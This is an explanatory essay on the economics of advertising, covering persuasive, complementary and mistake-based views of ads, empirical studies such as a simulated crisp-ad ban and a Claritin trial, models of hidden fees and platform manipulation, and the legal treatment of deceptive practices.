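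We can check this with a very weak ad for coffee that moves demand only from p = 10 − q to p = 10.20 − q. The price rises by 10 cents to $6.10, and the household buys 4.1 kilos. If the ad costs 81 cents, profit doesn't change. The formula gives a loss of 40 cents, which is 4 kilos times 10 cents. The exact loss is 41.5 cents judged by the old tastes and 39.5 cents judged by the new. For the stronger $8 ad, the formula gives a loss of $3, while the exact losses are $4.50 and $2.50. The two standards give nearly the same result for small ads, but their results differ more as ads become more powerful.

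The result depends on the price going up. By the same reasoning, Tremblay and Tremblay note, a monopolist advertises the right amount if the price stays the same and too little if it falls. Bagwell finds mixed evidence on whether ads raise prices, and eyeglass prices were lower in states that allowed eyeglass advertising. But Dixit and Norman also studied markets with a few large firms and markets with many small ones, and found an even stronger case that advertising is excessive than under monopoly.

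### The replies to Dixit and Norman

The formula leaves out any extra enjoyment people get from what they already bought. In the coffee example, the ad adds $2 to the value of each of the first 4 kilos. That $8 is the whole difference between the second row of the table, where total surplus falls by $2.50, and the third, where it rises by $5.50. Franklin Fisher and John McGowan objected to this omission in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare* (1979). According to Bagwell, they argued that people may value the prestige that advertising gives a product, in which case even an ad that raises the price can be worth having.

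Dixit and Norman replied in the same issue of the journal, under the same title (1979). Their method can use people's tastes from either before or after the ad, but it must use the same tastes to judge both situations. This is reasonable because purchases show only how much more someone wants to have the coffee than to go without it. The ad may have made coffee more enjoyable by $2 a kilo, or it may have made going without coffee feel worse by the same amount, as when an ad convinces people that their guests will think them stingy. Demand would rise to p = 12 − q in both cases, but the household would gain only in the first. Fisher and McGowan's objection therefore shows that advertising could be beneficial, but sales alone can't show whether it is.

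Carl Shapiro, in another comment titled *Advertising and Welfare* (1980), found a separate problem that appears when there is more than one buyer. Suppose Ann would pay $30 for a lamp and Ben would pay $20, and a lamp costs the shop $15. The shop charges $30 and sells only to Ann. An ad then makes Ben willing to pay $50 and has no effect on Ann. The shop now earns the most by charging $50 and selling only to Ben. By the new tastes, moving the lamp from Ann to Ben is a gain of $20, because she values it at $30 and he values it at $50. Dixit and Norman's method misses this gain because it uses the market's demand curve. The first lamp on the new curve is worth $50, so the method values the lamp at $50 even when Ann has it.

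Shapiro's correction shows that advertising that raises the price isn't always excessive when judged by people's new tastes, but it doesn't justify such advertising by their old tastes. By their old tastes, the lamp has gone from someone who values it at $30 to someone who values it at $20, which is a further loss.

Sometimes persuasion harms its audience by any standard. Steedman shows this in a model of two trading groups, one of which uses some of its goods to change the other's tastes. Suppose beekeepers have 100 jars of honey and dairy farmers have 100 cheeses. At first they swap 50 jars for 50 cheeses. The beekeepers then use up 4 jars on promotion, and the farmers become willing to give 1.25 cheeses for a jar. The beekeepers keep 48 jars and trade the other 48 for 60 cheeses. The farmers end up with 48 jars and 40 cheeses, less of both than before, so they are worse off by their old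 tastes, their new tastes or any others in which more is better. This happens because promotion changes the terms of trade without adding to the stock of goods. When persuasion also increases production, as in the coffee example, buyers end up with more of the product, and whether they are better off again depends on which tastes we judge by.

### When persuasion becomes cheaper

Suppose AI tools cut the cost of the coffee ad from $8 to $1 without making it any more or less persuasive. The seller still charges $7 and the household still buys 5 kilos, because the cost of the ad doesn't affect the most profitable price. The household therefore still loses $5.50 judged by its old tastes and $3.50 judged by its new ones. But because the seller saves $7, the ad now raises total surplus, by $2.50 judged by the old tastes and $4.50 judged by the new ones.

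Total surplus can rise even when measured by the household's old tastes, because the monopolist was selling too little coffee. The household valued each of the first 8 kilos at more than the $2 it costs to produce, but at $6 a kilo it bought only 4. The ad gets it to buy a fifth kilo, which is worth $5.50 by its old tastes and so adds $3.50 of surplus before the cost of the ad. The household gets none of that surplus, because it pays $7 for the fifth kilo and $1 more for each of the other four.

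The seller will run this ad if it costs less than $9. Judged by the old tastes, the ad lowers total surplus if it costs between $3.50 and $9, and raises it if it costs less than $3.50. A fall in cost can therefore be bad for society at first and good later. If the cost drops from $10 to $8, the seller starts running an ad that lowers total surplus. If it drops further to $1, the ad raises total surplus. The household is worse off whenever the ad runs, however little it costs to produce.

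Sellers may also pay more for an ad than it costs society. Dixit and Norman's calculation assumes that the advertising industry makes no surplus, but an ad platform with a large audience can make one. Suppose AI writes the coffee ad for almost nothing, and a platform charges $8 to show it but uses only $1 of resources. The seller gains $1, the platform gains $7 and the household loses $5.50, judged by its old tastes. Total surplus rises by $2.50, the same as when the seller pays $1, but most of the gain goes to the platform.

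AI might also make ads more persuasive, for instance by testing many versions. In an extreme case, a $1 ad moves demand from p = 10 − q to p = 20 − q. The seller raises the price to $11 and sells 9 kilos. Its profit after paying for the ad rises from $16 to $80. Judged by its old tastes, the household pays $99 for coffee worth $49.50, and is $57.50 worse off than before the ad. The seller gains $64, so total surplus still rises by $6.50.

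Judged by the new tastes, the household loses only $7.50 and total surplus rises by $56.50. A regulator who looked only at total surplus would approve of the ad under either the old or the new tastes, even though the household loses in both cases. The seller gains enough to compensate the household, but nothing in the market makes it do so. Cheaper and stronger persuasion can therefore raise total surplus while harming the people it persuades.

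Dixit and Norman's result holds here too. Judged by the old tastes, the ninth kilo is worth $1.50 and costs $2 to produce. So although this ad is better for society than no ad, a slightly weaker ad that cost the same would have created more total surplus.

### A simulated ban on crisp advertising

*The effects of banning advertising in junk food markets* (Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell, 2018) estimates what would happen if Britain banned advertising for potato crisps. Crisps are a good test of the persuasive view because their ads contain little information. Many show celebrities endorsing brands that are already well known.

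The researchers knew when each crisp ad ran and on which television station. They combined this with records of what individual people watched and bought, including crisps eaten away from home. People of the same age and background see different numbers of ads because they happen to watch different programmes, and this variation helps separate the effect of the ads from other reasons for buying crisps. The statistical model allows an ad for one brand to either reduce or increase other brands' sales, and the researchers found both effects.

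Overall, advertising made the market larger. It also made people less sensitive to price, less willing to pay for healthier crisps and more likely to choose large packs. Dubois and colleagues used these estimates to simulate a market without ads. If prices stayed the same, the quantity of crisps sold would fall by about 15%. But without ads, firms would compete harder on price. Prices would fall by 4% on average, according to a 2017 summary of the study by the Toulouse School of Economics, and the quantity sold would fall by only about 10%. People who gave up crisps would be more likely to switch to other junk food than to healthier snacks, which would further reduce the health benefit.

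The price result matches Dixit and Norman's assumption that advertising makes the product more expensive. British crisp sales were worth over £2 billion in 2011, so a 4% price cut would save buyers very roughly £70 million a year on the crisps they still bought, which is a gain by any standard.

Whether the ads themselves help or harm consumers depends on the standard used to judge them. An earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Banning Advertising on Demand, Supply and Welfare* (2014), calculated a ban's effect on consumers in two ways. If advertising distorts people's choices, a ban makes them better off, because they choose according to their true preferences and also pay less. If advertising is part of what people enjoy about a brand, a ban makes them worse off, because they lose enjoyment that is worth more to them than the lower prices. The predicted sales are the same in both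 calculations. The 2017 summary shows some crisp ads and leaves readers to decide whether the ads distort choices or add enjoyment.

The simulation models a complete ban in a market where no brands enter or leave. Actual restrictions are narrower, and firms can move their spending elsewhere. Nesta, a British foundation, points out that current British restrictions do not cover outdoor advertising. After inflation, spending on television ads for food and drink fell by 40% between 2004 and 2024, while spending on outdoor ads more than tripled to £651 million.

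## Advertising as part of what is bought

George Stigler, whose work on search costs supports the informative view, later helped to found the complementary view. On this view tastes never change, so economists judging an ad's effect on a crisp eater don't have to choose between that person's tastes before and after seeing it. They ask instead what the ad does for the people who see it, whether or not they buy.

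### How an ad can sell without changing tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should explain behaviour through prices and incomes, never through changes in taste. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They admitted that nobody can prove this assumption directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains.

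In their theory, people want things such as nourishment or prestige, which a household makes for itself out of the goods it buys, its time and what it knows. Berries aren't food to someone who can't tell whether they are poisonous. Ads supply some of the knowledge, so they change how much the household gets from a purchase. In the simplest version,

Z = g(A) × x

where x is the quantity of the product, A is the advertising that reaches the household, g(A) is how much prestige (or whatever else it wants) the household gets from each unit, and Z is the total. More advertising raises g(A), though by less and less. If the product costs p, a unit of prestige costs p ÷ g(A).

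Suppose a $100 watch brings its owner 10 units of prestige, at $10 a unit. If advertising raises this to 12.5 units and the price stays the same, a unit costs only $8 and people buy more watches, although their taste for prestige hasn't changed. But if cars, furs and parties all supply prestige at $10 a unit, the watchmaker can raise the price to $125, and customers then pay the same $10 a unit as before.

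Stigler and Becker argued that a firm with many rivals may gain more from advertising than a firm with few, whereas the persuasive view associates heavy advertising with weak competition. For example, a watchmaker with many rivals in the market for prestige can sell the extra prestige its advertising creates without pushing down the price of prestige. They pointed out that this assumes a firm in a crowded market can still make its product stand out.

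The theory is less useful for judging whether buyers benefit, because the knowledge ads supply can be "real or fancied". If someone pays $125 for a watch that really brings only 10 units of prestige, the equation predicts the sale correctly, but the buyer has overpaid by $25. Ads may make a belief about a watch's prestige true, because the watch impresses people who have seen them, but they can't make a lamp last ten years.

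### Paying to see an ad

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, put the ad itself among the things that people consume. In their model a person's utility, a measure of how well off the person is, depends on three quantities:

U = U(A, X, Y)

A person's utility U depends on A, the advertising they see, X, the quantity of the advertised product, and Y, everything else. Advertising is a good if more of A raises U while X and Y stay the same, and a bad if it lowers U. It is a complement to the product if more of A raises the benefit of an extra unit of X (∂²U/∂A∂X > 0). Films and popcorn are complements because each makes the other more enjoyable. In this model, an ad that raises sales must be a complement to the product, but it need not be a good.

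According to Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, a summary of the theory with comments from both economists, an ad is a good if people would pay to see it, and a bad if they would pay to be rid of it or want compensation for putting up with it. By this test, horror films are goods even though they frighten people, and garbage is a bad. Viewers don't have to pay in practice, because collecting a fee from everyone who glances at an ad would be very difficult.

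Becker and Murphy found some support in a psychological study in which people paid more attention to ads for a car after buying it. If ads and cars are complements, owning the car should make its ads more enjoyable. The buyers may also have been looking for reassurance that they had chosen well.

The two economists thought that radio and television ads tend to make viewers worse off by stirring up anxiety, envy or guilt. Such ads can still sell products, just as divorce or unemployment can lead people to drink more. To make up for the ads, broadcasters have to offer programmes that people like. Becker preferred to say that "programming compensates for the advertising" rather than that advertising pays for the programming.

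### When the market supplies too much or too little

The complementary view puts back what Fisher and McGowan missed in Dixit and Norman's formula, the ad's worth to the people who see it. Len Nichols worked out the monopoly case in 1985. If a monopolist advertises slightly more than the most profitable amount, the change in total surplus is Dixit and Norman's −qΔp plus one new term, v:

ΔW ≈ v − qΔp

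Here v is the most the audience would pay for the extra advertising, including any extra enjoyment of the product, and qΔp is again the quantity sold times the price rise. The monopolist is advertising too little if v is larger than qΔp, and too much if it is smaller.

Suppose a slightly longer ad campaign would raise the price of a pair of shoes by 10 cents, so that 1,000 buyers would pay $100 more in total. If the audience would pay $300 for the extra ads, total surplus rises by $200. If it would pay only $40, surplus falls by $60, so a firm can advertise too much even when people like the ads. If the audience would pay $50 to avoid the extra ads, surplus falls by $150. When advertising leaves the price unchanged, a monopolist supplies too little of any ad that people like, because it can't charge them for all the enjoyment.

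Becker and Murphy list further conditions, including the degree of competition and whether advertisers sell their ads to consumers. In the watch example, competition sets the price of prestige, and the watchmaker collects the full value of the extra prestige through the price of the watch. The watchmaker therefore advertises the right amount, provided that the prestige is real and doesn't make other people worse off. When a few firms earn high margins, each also gains by taking customers from the others, which increases advertising.

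People have some control over ads that they buy or that come with something they can refuse. A magazine with too many dull ads loses readers. People walking past a billboard can't refuse it, so the advertiser has no reason to consider their annoyance, and the market can supply too many billboards, just as it supplies too much pollution.

### Ads that nobody would choose

John Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, accepted Becker and Murphy's willingness-to-pay test and argued that by this test most television ads are bads, because people watch them in exchange for the programmes. He thought billboards were worse, because they take people's attention and give nothing in return. He proposed taxing them at rates comparable to what television stations charge for ads. He allowed that ads might still be an acceptable way to pay for broadcasting.

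Several readers of Quiggin's blog post disagreed. One liked looking at billboards on a dull stretch of interstate, and another pointed out that people may enjoy them only while driving, so the lack of paying visitors proves little. A third thought that fashion magazines would not sell without their ads. Quiggin's inference is hasty, because advertisers would attach even enjoyable ads to programmes if they had no practical way to charge for them. Someone who watches a programme worth $1 to her might lose 90 cents' worth of enjoyment to the ads, or none. Comparing people who get the same service with and without ads, as researchers have done on Facebook, provides better evidence.

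Quiggin's other point is harder to answer and resembles Dixit and Norman's reply about coffee. Ads may sell shoes by making the wearer feel like a basketball star, or by making people discontented with what they already own.

Suppose Ann's old shoes are worth $60 to her and a new pair would be worth $100. She can wear only one pair, so she would pay at most $40 for the new ones. One ad tells a story that adds $30 to the value of the new pair. Another embarrasses her about the old pair and takes $30 off its value. Either ad alone raises the most she would pay to $70.

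| | Change for Ann if the new shoes cost $60 and she buys them | Change for Ann if they cost $80 and she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ad that adds $30 to the new pair | +$10 | $0 |
| Ad that takes $30 off the old pair | −$20 | −$30 |

The shop makes the same sales with either ad. At a price of $60, Ann would have paid up to $10 to see the first ad and up to $20 to avoid seeing the second. The embarrassing ad does the most harm when she doesn't buy, and the shop has no record of that.

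Quiggin concluded that Becker and Murphy's model supports Galbraith in most respects. One reader, Neel Krishnaswami, replied that Galbraith thought firms could manage people's tastes, which the model rules out by assumption. Krishnaswami is right about the theories, but Ann's loss doesn't depend on any change of taste. The remaining disagreement is mostly about consent. In Becker and Murphy's model, a viewer who keeps watching has accepted the ads in exchange for the programme, but this reasoning holds only if she knows what the ads do to her.

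### A drug that worked better after its ads

The most direct evidence that an ad can change what a product does for its user comes from a drug trial that Emir Kamenica, Robert Naclerio and Anup Malani published in 2013. They recruited 340 people, some with allergies and some without, and injected them with histamine, which causes allergic swelling (Chicago Booth Review, 2013). Everyone then took a tablet of the allergy drug Claritin and watched a film. A random half of the people with allergies, and a random half of those without, saw Claritin ads during the film. The rest saw ads for Zyrtec, a competing pill.

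UChicago Medicine's *Advertising that makes your allergy meds work better* adds that the researchers repeated the injection halfway through the film, *Shakespeare in Love*, and again at the end. The technician who traced the swelling didn't know which ads each person had seen, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah.

*Do Negative DTC Ads Improve a Drug's Efficacy viz-a-viz the Competition?*, a post on a drug-marketing site, quotes a journal synopsis that gives the numbers ("DTC" means direct to consumer). Among people without allergies, the tablet reduced the swelling by 31% in those who saw Claritin ads and by 25% in those who saw Zyrtec ads. Among people with allergies, the reduction was 28% whichever ads they saw. People without allergies also believed more strongly in Claritin after seeing its ads. The researchers suggested that allergy sufferers already knew how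 well the drug worked, so ads could not change their minds much.

This looks like an example of Stigler and Becker's equation, with the same tablet giving more relief because of an ad. But the comparison group saw Zyrtec ads, which, according to NEJM Journal Watch, told viewers that Zyrtec works two hours faster than Claritin. The Claritin ads may have made the tablet more effective, or the Zyrtec ads may have made it less effective after people had already taken it, which would be an example of Quiggin's second kind of ad. A third group that saw no drug ads could have shown which explanation was right. The difference also appeared only in people who had little reason to take the drug, and an effect confined to one subgroup is more likely to be due to chance. The effect might matter most to new allergy sufferers, who make up as many as 15% of antihistamine patients.

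### National advertising and life satisfaction

If many ads work by making people discontented, people in countries that advertise more should become less satisfied. *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues, 2019) tests this using surveys of just over 900,000 people in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011, who rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 4. It compares their answers with each country's earlier spending on ads, adjusting for age, work, marriage, education, national income and unemployment, as well as for lasting differences between countries and changes common to all of them.

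Satisfaction tended to fall after advertising rose. The researchers estimated that doubling a country's advertising over three years would lower satisfaction by about 3%, or 0.09 points. They used an approximation that works best for small changes, and the exact calculation from their coefficient gives about 0.07 points. For comparison, being married was associated with 0.17 points more satisfaction and being unemployed with 0.38 points less. The researchers found no sign that falling satisfaction predicted more advertising.

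Michel and colleagues say that their data do not support a strictly causal interpretation, and some of their results fit the discontent theory poorly. When they analyzed each medium separately, only newspaper and magazine advertising was associated with lower satisfaction. The estimate for television was positive, though chance could explain it. Becker and Murphy, by contrast, expected broadcast ads to be worse for people than printed ones. When Michel and colleagues excluded Turkey and the formerly communist countries and split the years into two halves, every estimate was still negative, but none was statistically significant.

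Other changes could explain part of the pattern. In the study's simplest comparison, satisfaction improved most in the ten places where advertising grew least. Eight of these were formerly communist countries, where much else was changing. The study gives reason to take Quiggin's concern seriously, but it is weak evidence about how much harm ads do, and it can't show which ads are harmful.

### Stories, portraits and insults written for one person

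AI can write an ad for a single viewer, and the complementary view doesn't settle whether such ads are good for viewers in general. Suppose a coffee company finds out that someone once hiked in Peru, and its AI writes her a story about the hillside farm where the beans grew. If she enjoys the coffee more because of the story, the story may be a good. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to get the same coffee with either a tailored story or a plain label, and ask how much they enjoy it over several weeks. The coffee would have to be free, because otherwise the stories would also affect who drinks it. The researchers could then reveal which details the AI had invented, and if the extra enjoyment vanished, it had depended on a false belief.

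A clothes shop might generate a picture of the viewer wearing its coat. An accurate picture gives him ordinary information about whether the coat suits him, and he may also enjoy looking at it. A picture that makes him look slimmer than he is misleads him. To check for this, the shop could compare the generated pictures with photographs of buyers in the real coat, and see whether buyers who saw pictures of themselves return more coats than those who saw a professional model. The shop could test whether the picture is a good in its own right by charging viewers a few cents to see it or offering them a few cents to skip it. Researchers would also have to ask viewers who didn't buy how they feel about their own clothes and bodies, and compare their answers with those of people who saw no picture.

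The tailored insult is the hardest to detect. Suppose Ann tells an assistant that she is nervous about a job interview, and an ad warns her that interviewers notice worn shoes. If that is true, the warning may be useful. If it isn't, the ad lowers the value of her old shoes to her from $60 to $30, and she buys a new pair for $60. Buying leaves her $10 better off than keeping the devalued shoes, so she may even be grateful for the ad, and a customer survey would probably count it as a success. But she is $20 worse off than if she had never seen it. Detecting that loss requires comparing everyone who saw the ad, including those who bought nothing, with people who never saw it.

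Tailoring also makes the willingness-to-pay test harder, because people can't put a price on a message that nobody has written yet. Researchers could instead show people tailored ads for a week, then ask what they would pay for another week or how much they would want to be paid to accept one. Someone who doesn't realize that the ads put them in a bad mood will ask for too little, so the researchers would also need to randomly assign people to see tailored ads or not, and compare the two groups' moods.

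## Mistaken choices and manipulation

An ad can sell a lamp by leading the buyer into a mistake, without informing her, changing her tastes or making the lamp more enjoyable to own. Suppose a lamp is worth $40 to Ann. A shop advertises it for $30 and mentions in the small print that it takes only the shop's own bulbs, which will cost $25 over the lamp's life. Ann misses the small print and buys the lamp. She pays $55 in all for something worth $40 to her, so she loses $15.

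Ann's tastes have not changed, so it makes no difference whether we judge her purchase by her old tastes or her new ones. But her demand for the lamp is misleading. She was willing to pay $40 and paid $30, which suggests that she gained $10. To find her loss, an economist has to judge that the purchase was a mistake, and needs a better reason for doing so than disliking the lamp.

### Which choices count

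Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose. This doesn't work if Ann picks the brass lamp on one web page and the paper lamp on another that offers the same two lamps. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule for such cases. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect a choice but shouldn't affect how we judge the outcome, such as which option is labelled the default. One option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Ann picks each lamp when the other is available, so the rule doesn't rank them.

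They suggest deciding whether a feature is ancillary by asking whether it would still matter to the person if someone else made the choice. A car's colour would still matter, because its meaning doesn't depend on who chose the car. By the same reasoning, the prestige that ads give a watch is part of the product, since the watch would bring the same prestige if it were a gift. A countdown clock on a shopping page is ancillary, because it affects only the person choosing.

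The rule ranks more options if economists can set some choices aside. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice when the person misunderstood the options, perhaps through inattention, poor memory or a wrong forecast. Suppose someone picks one option after hearing both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide. They define a mistake as a choice that was made in a suspect situation, such as the dark room, and that the person's other choices contradict. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who steps into the road after looking only to the left. The visitor knows that the traffic comes from the right, and doesn't want to be hit. Ann's purchase is a mistake in the same sense if she declines to buy the lamp whenever the page shows the full $55.

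Temptation is harder to judge. A woman may decide in the morning to skip dessert, then buy a cinnamon roll in the afternoon because it smells good. We could trust the morning choice because she made it calmly, or the afternoon choice because she appreciated the pleasure only then. Bernheim and Rangel argue that we can't tell from her choices which one to trust. If we ask her which of the two she would rather follow, her answer is a third choice, made at a particular moment like the others.

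One objection is that this approach is paternalistic, because an economist who calls a purchase a mistake overrules the buyer. Bernheim and Rangel reply that their method always relies on some of the person's own choices and never contradicts a choice the person makes consistently. They accept paternalism only where nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia or very young children. In those cases, they would look at what similar people with unimpaired judgement choose.

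This answers much of the objection, but economists still have to decide which situations are suspect. Bernheim and Rangel would let them treat a situation as provisionally suspect without hard evidence if reasonable people agree that it makes clear thinking difficult. An economist who dislikes cinnamon rolls could abuse this rule to dismiss people's choice to buy them. To prevent that, economists should have to name the fact that the buyer misunderstood and check whether correcting it changes the choice. They can do this for Ann, who didn't know about the bulbs, but most people who buy a cinnamon roll already know that it contains sugar.

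### How competition can reward mistakes

A rival may not tell Ann about the bulbs, even though honesty might seem a good way to win her business. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why, using the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to provide. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80, and the hotel still covers its costs.

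A new hotel could charge $100, make the extras free and warn everyone about its rivals' charges. But a guest who hears the warning can take a rival's $80 room and avoid the extras by using her own phone and arriving by taxi. If she would pay $10 to avoid that inconvenience, her total cost is $90, so she stays with the rival. The new hotel has taught its rivals' customers to avoid the extra charges without gaining any of them. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it arises even when the warning costs nothing to send.

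In their model, hotels can profitably hide the price of extras if

α > e ÷ p̄

where α is the share of guests who don't think about extras, e is what it costs a guest to avoid them, and p̄ is the most a hotel can charge for them. Here the threshold is 10 ÷ 20, or half of all guests. A hotel that charges $20 sells extras only to the unaware, while one that openly charges $10 can sell them to everyone, so the higher price earns more only if over half the guests are unaware.

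Suppose 60% of guests are unaware. Perfect competition brings the room price down to $88, so unaware guests pay $108 in total. The others pay $88 and bear $10 of inconvenience, for a total cost of $98. The unaware guests subsidise them, so they have no reason to leave. The loss averages $4 per guest, because 40% of guests bear $10 of inconvenience to avoid extras that the hotel could have provided at no cost.

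The formula implies that AI assistants can make it profitable for hotels to hide such charges if only careful guests think to use them. If 30% of guests are unaware of the extras, which is below the 50% threshold, hotels charge $90 for the room and $10 for the extras, and everyone pays $100. Now suppose an assistant reduces the inconvenience of avoiding the extras from the equivalent of $10 to $4, but only for careful guests. The threshold falls to 20%, so hiding becomes profitable. The room now costs $94, careful guests bear a total of $98 including the inconvenience, and unaware guests pay $114. An assistant that showed every guest the full price before booking would have the opposite effect, because it would reduce the number of unaware guests.

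Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that many people are unaware of such prices. In a British survey, half of the respondents had no information about their own bank's fees for common services. Only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. People learn, and bank customers tend to pay fewer such fees the longer they have an account. But new customers keep arriving, and firms invent new ways to hide prices.

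George Akerlof and Robert Shiller made a much broader argument in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*. A "phool" is a person whose weakness someone else can profit from. In their view, as The New York Review of Books explains, exploitation doesn't require malice, because companies that don't exploit weaknesses lose out to those that do. Free markets produce trades that benefit both sides, but they also produce "good-for-me/bad-for-you's", a phrase quoted in Washington Monthly's *The Invisible Scam* (2015).

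A review on Econlib objects that if exploitation were this pervasive, people would do best to buy nothing. It argues that competition, cultural norms and regulation keep many markets reasonably honest. A review in the Claremont Review of Books suggests that some of the book's examples may reflect the authors' own tastes, since they seem to disapprove of Cinnabon, a chain that sells cinnamon rolls in airports. Both criticisms have some force. The hotel model is more useful than the general claim because it shows when exploitation survives competition, and researchers can measure those conditions.

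The selection argument applies to software that tests many versions of an ad, because the software will keep a version that sells well even if it does so only because buyers overlook the cost of bulbs.

### A platform that knows which flaws show late

Buyers could have looked up hidden charges, but *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) studies product flaws that buyers can discover only through use. Some poor products seem good at first, and a platform with data on many similar users can tell in advance which products these are.

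In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, each of which is either good or bad. Some bad products start out "glossy", meaning that their faults don't show yet. The gloss eventually wears off, after which the user may notice a fault. Until then, the user grows more confident:

dμ/dt = μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ

where μ is the user's estimate of the chance that the product is good, λ is the chance that a bad product would still be glossy, and γ is the rate at which faults show up once the gloss has gone. The user knows that glossy products exist, and reasons correctly from what she sees. Her only error is failing to realise that the platform knows which products are glossy, so she learns nothing from the fact that it chose to offer her this one.

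Suppose a good phone game is worth $1 a day to a user and a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks that each of two games has a 50% chance of being good, and that half of all bad games are glossy. The platform charges what she thinks a game is worth, which is 50 cents a day at first. Without better data, the platform has no reason to prefer either game, and she breaks even on average.

Now suppose the platform learns that the first game is glossy, and therefore bad, and that the second isn't. The chance that the second game is good rises to two in three. If gloss wears off within a day or so, the platform does better by offering the second game, because the user would soon give up on the first. She gets a game worth 67 cents a day on average and at first pays 50 cents a day for it. If gloss lasts for years, the platform prefers to offer the first game. She finds no faults, becomes more confident,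 and pays a price that climbs from 50 cents towards 67 cents a day for a worthless game. The second game would have been riskier for the platform because there was a one-in-three chance that she would find a fault.

The same data can therefore help or harm the user, and the platform profits in both cases. When gloss lasts long enough, total surplus falls as well, because the user ends up with a worse product. This differs from the coffee ads that raised total surplus by getting people to buy more of something worth producing.

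A wider choice of products can increase the harm. In the example, each game has a one in four chance of being bad and glossy. The platform has a 44% chance of finding at least one such game among two, and a 94% chance among ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when gloss lasts long and users regard the products as about equally promising, adding products to an already large range lowers users' welfare.

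The result depends on users not understanding what the platform knows. If they did, they could treat any surprising recommendation as a warning, and the platform would gain nothing from its data. The model also has only one platform and doesn't estimate how long real products stay glossy. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limits on data collection, more transparency, and support for new platforms that can credibly commit to different policies. In their model, transparency would help only if users drew the right conclusion from it, so a notice that the platform "uses data to improve recommendations" probably wouldn't be enough.

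### Manipulation and its neighbours

Acemoglu and colleagues use "behavioral manipulation" to mean changing users' behaviour in ways that harm them. Most philosophers define manipulation by how an influence works, because honest but bad advice can also harm people. Deception works by creating a false belief, as when the shop tells Ann that any bulb will fit. Coercion works by threats that leave no acceptable alternative, as when a landlord tells his tenants to buy his lamps or move out. Honest persuasion gives reasons that bear on the choice, such as a true statement that the lamp is easier on tired eyes. Manipulation is harder to define. An advertiser that waits until the night before Ann's job interview to mention her worn shoes may say nothing false and threaten nothing, but many people would still object.

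Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses. An ad shown because software has detected that the viewer is anxious fits this account, since the viewer can't see why it appeared. A charity appeal that openly tries to make viewers feel guilty is a hard case, because some viewers would call it manipulative even though nothing about it is hidden.

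In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle compared people's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. A manipulator tries to move another person's levers away from the settings the manipulator considers ideal. A salesman who tells Ann that worn shoes ruin interviews isn't manipulating her if he sincerely believes it, even if he is wrong. Automated advertising is harder to classify. If software picked a shoe ad making the same claim because the ad sold well in tests, perhaps nobody was trying to make Ann more anxious than she should be.

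Cass Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. By this standard, the sunset in a coffee ad may be slightly manipulative. The standard is harder to apply to a photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet, which works through disgust but may give smokers a more accurate sense of the risk than a number would.

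Michael Klenk proposed in 2021 that manipulators are careless, in that they want to influence someone but don't care whether their method helps that person see good reasons for the choice. This account fits automated advertising well, since software that maximises sales selects ads without regard to why people buy. But that is still true when the best-selling version of an ad happens to state the price clearly, and it would be odd to call that ad manipulative.

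A sensible definition for judging ads combines parts of these accounts. An ad is manipulative if it changes a person's choice by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, and they would object if they learned how it worked. This definition doesn't require secrecy, intent or harm. For example, an ad that plays on a man's fears may sell him a smoke alarm he badly needs.

Measuring an influence therefore doesn't show that it is manipulative. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in AI systems much like an ad's incremental effect, by comparing how likely users are to see or pick a product with and without the commercial intervention. Any extra sales could come from useful information, a new taste or a mistake. Qiu and Mei also want users and auditors to be able to contest an influence, for example by discounting it or opting out. This is difficult when the system changes how an answer frames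 the options instead of naming a product.

### What the law prohibits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces two relevant tests in American consumer law. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone, and under its 1983 policy statement, accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline. The shop that sold Ann her lamp could therefore face FTC action.

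A practice can be unfair without creating a false impression. The definition Congress wrote into law in 1994 covers practices that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss can count as substantial if it affects many people. The definition resembles a cost-benefit test and doesn't mention manipulation.

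The FTC has used these powers against designs that cause mistakes. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. An FTC rule that took effect in May 2025 requires hotels and sellers of event tickets to include mandatory fees in their advertised prices. The rule would do little about the hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's example, because sellers may still leave out optional extras such as parking.

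Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

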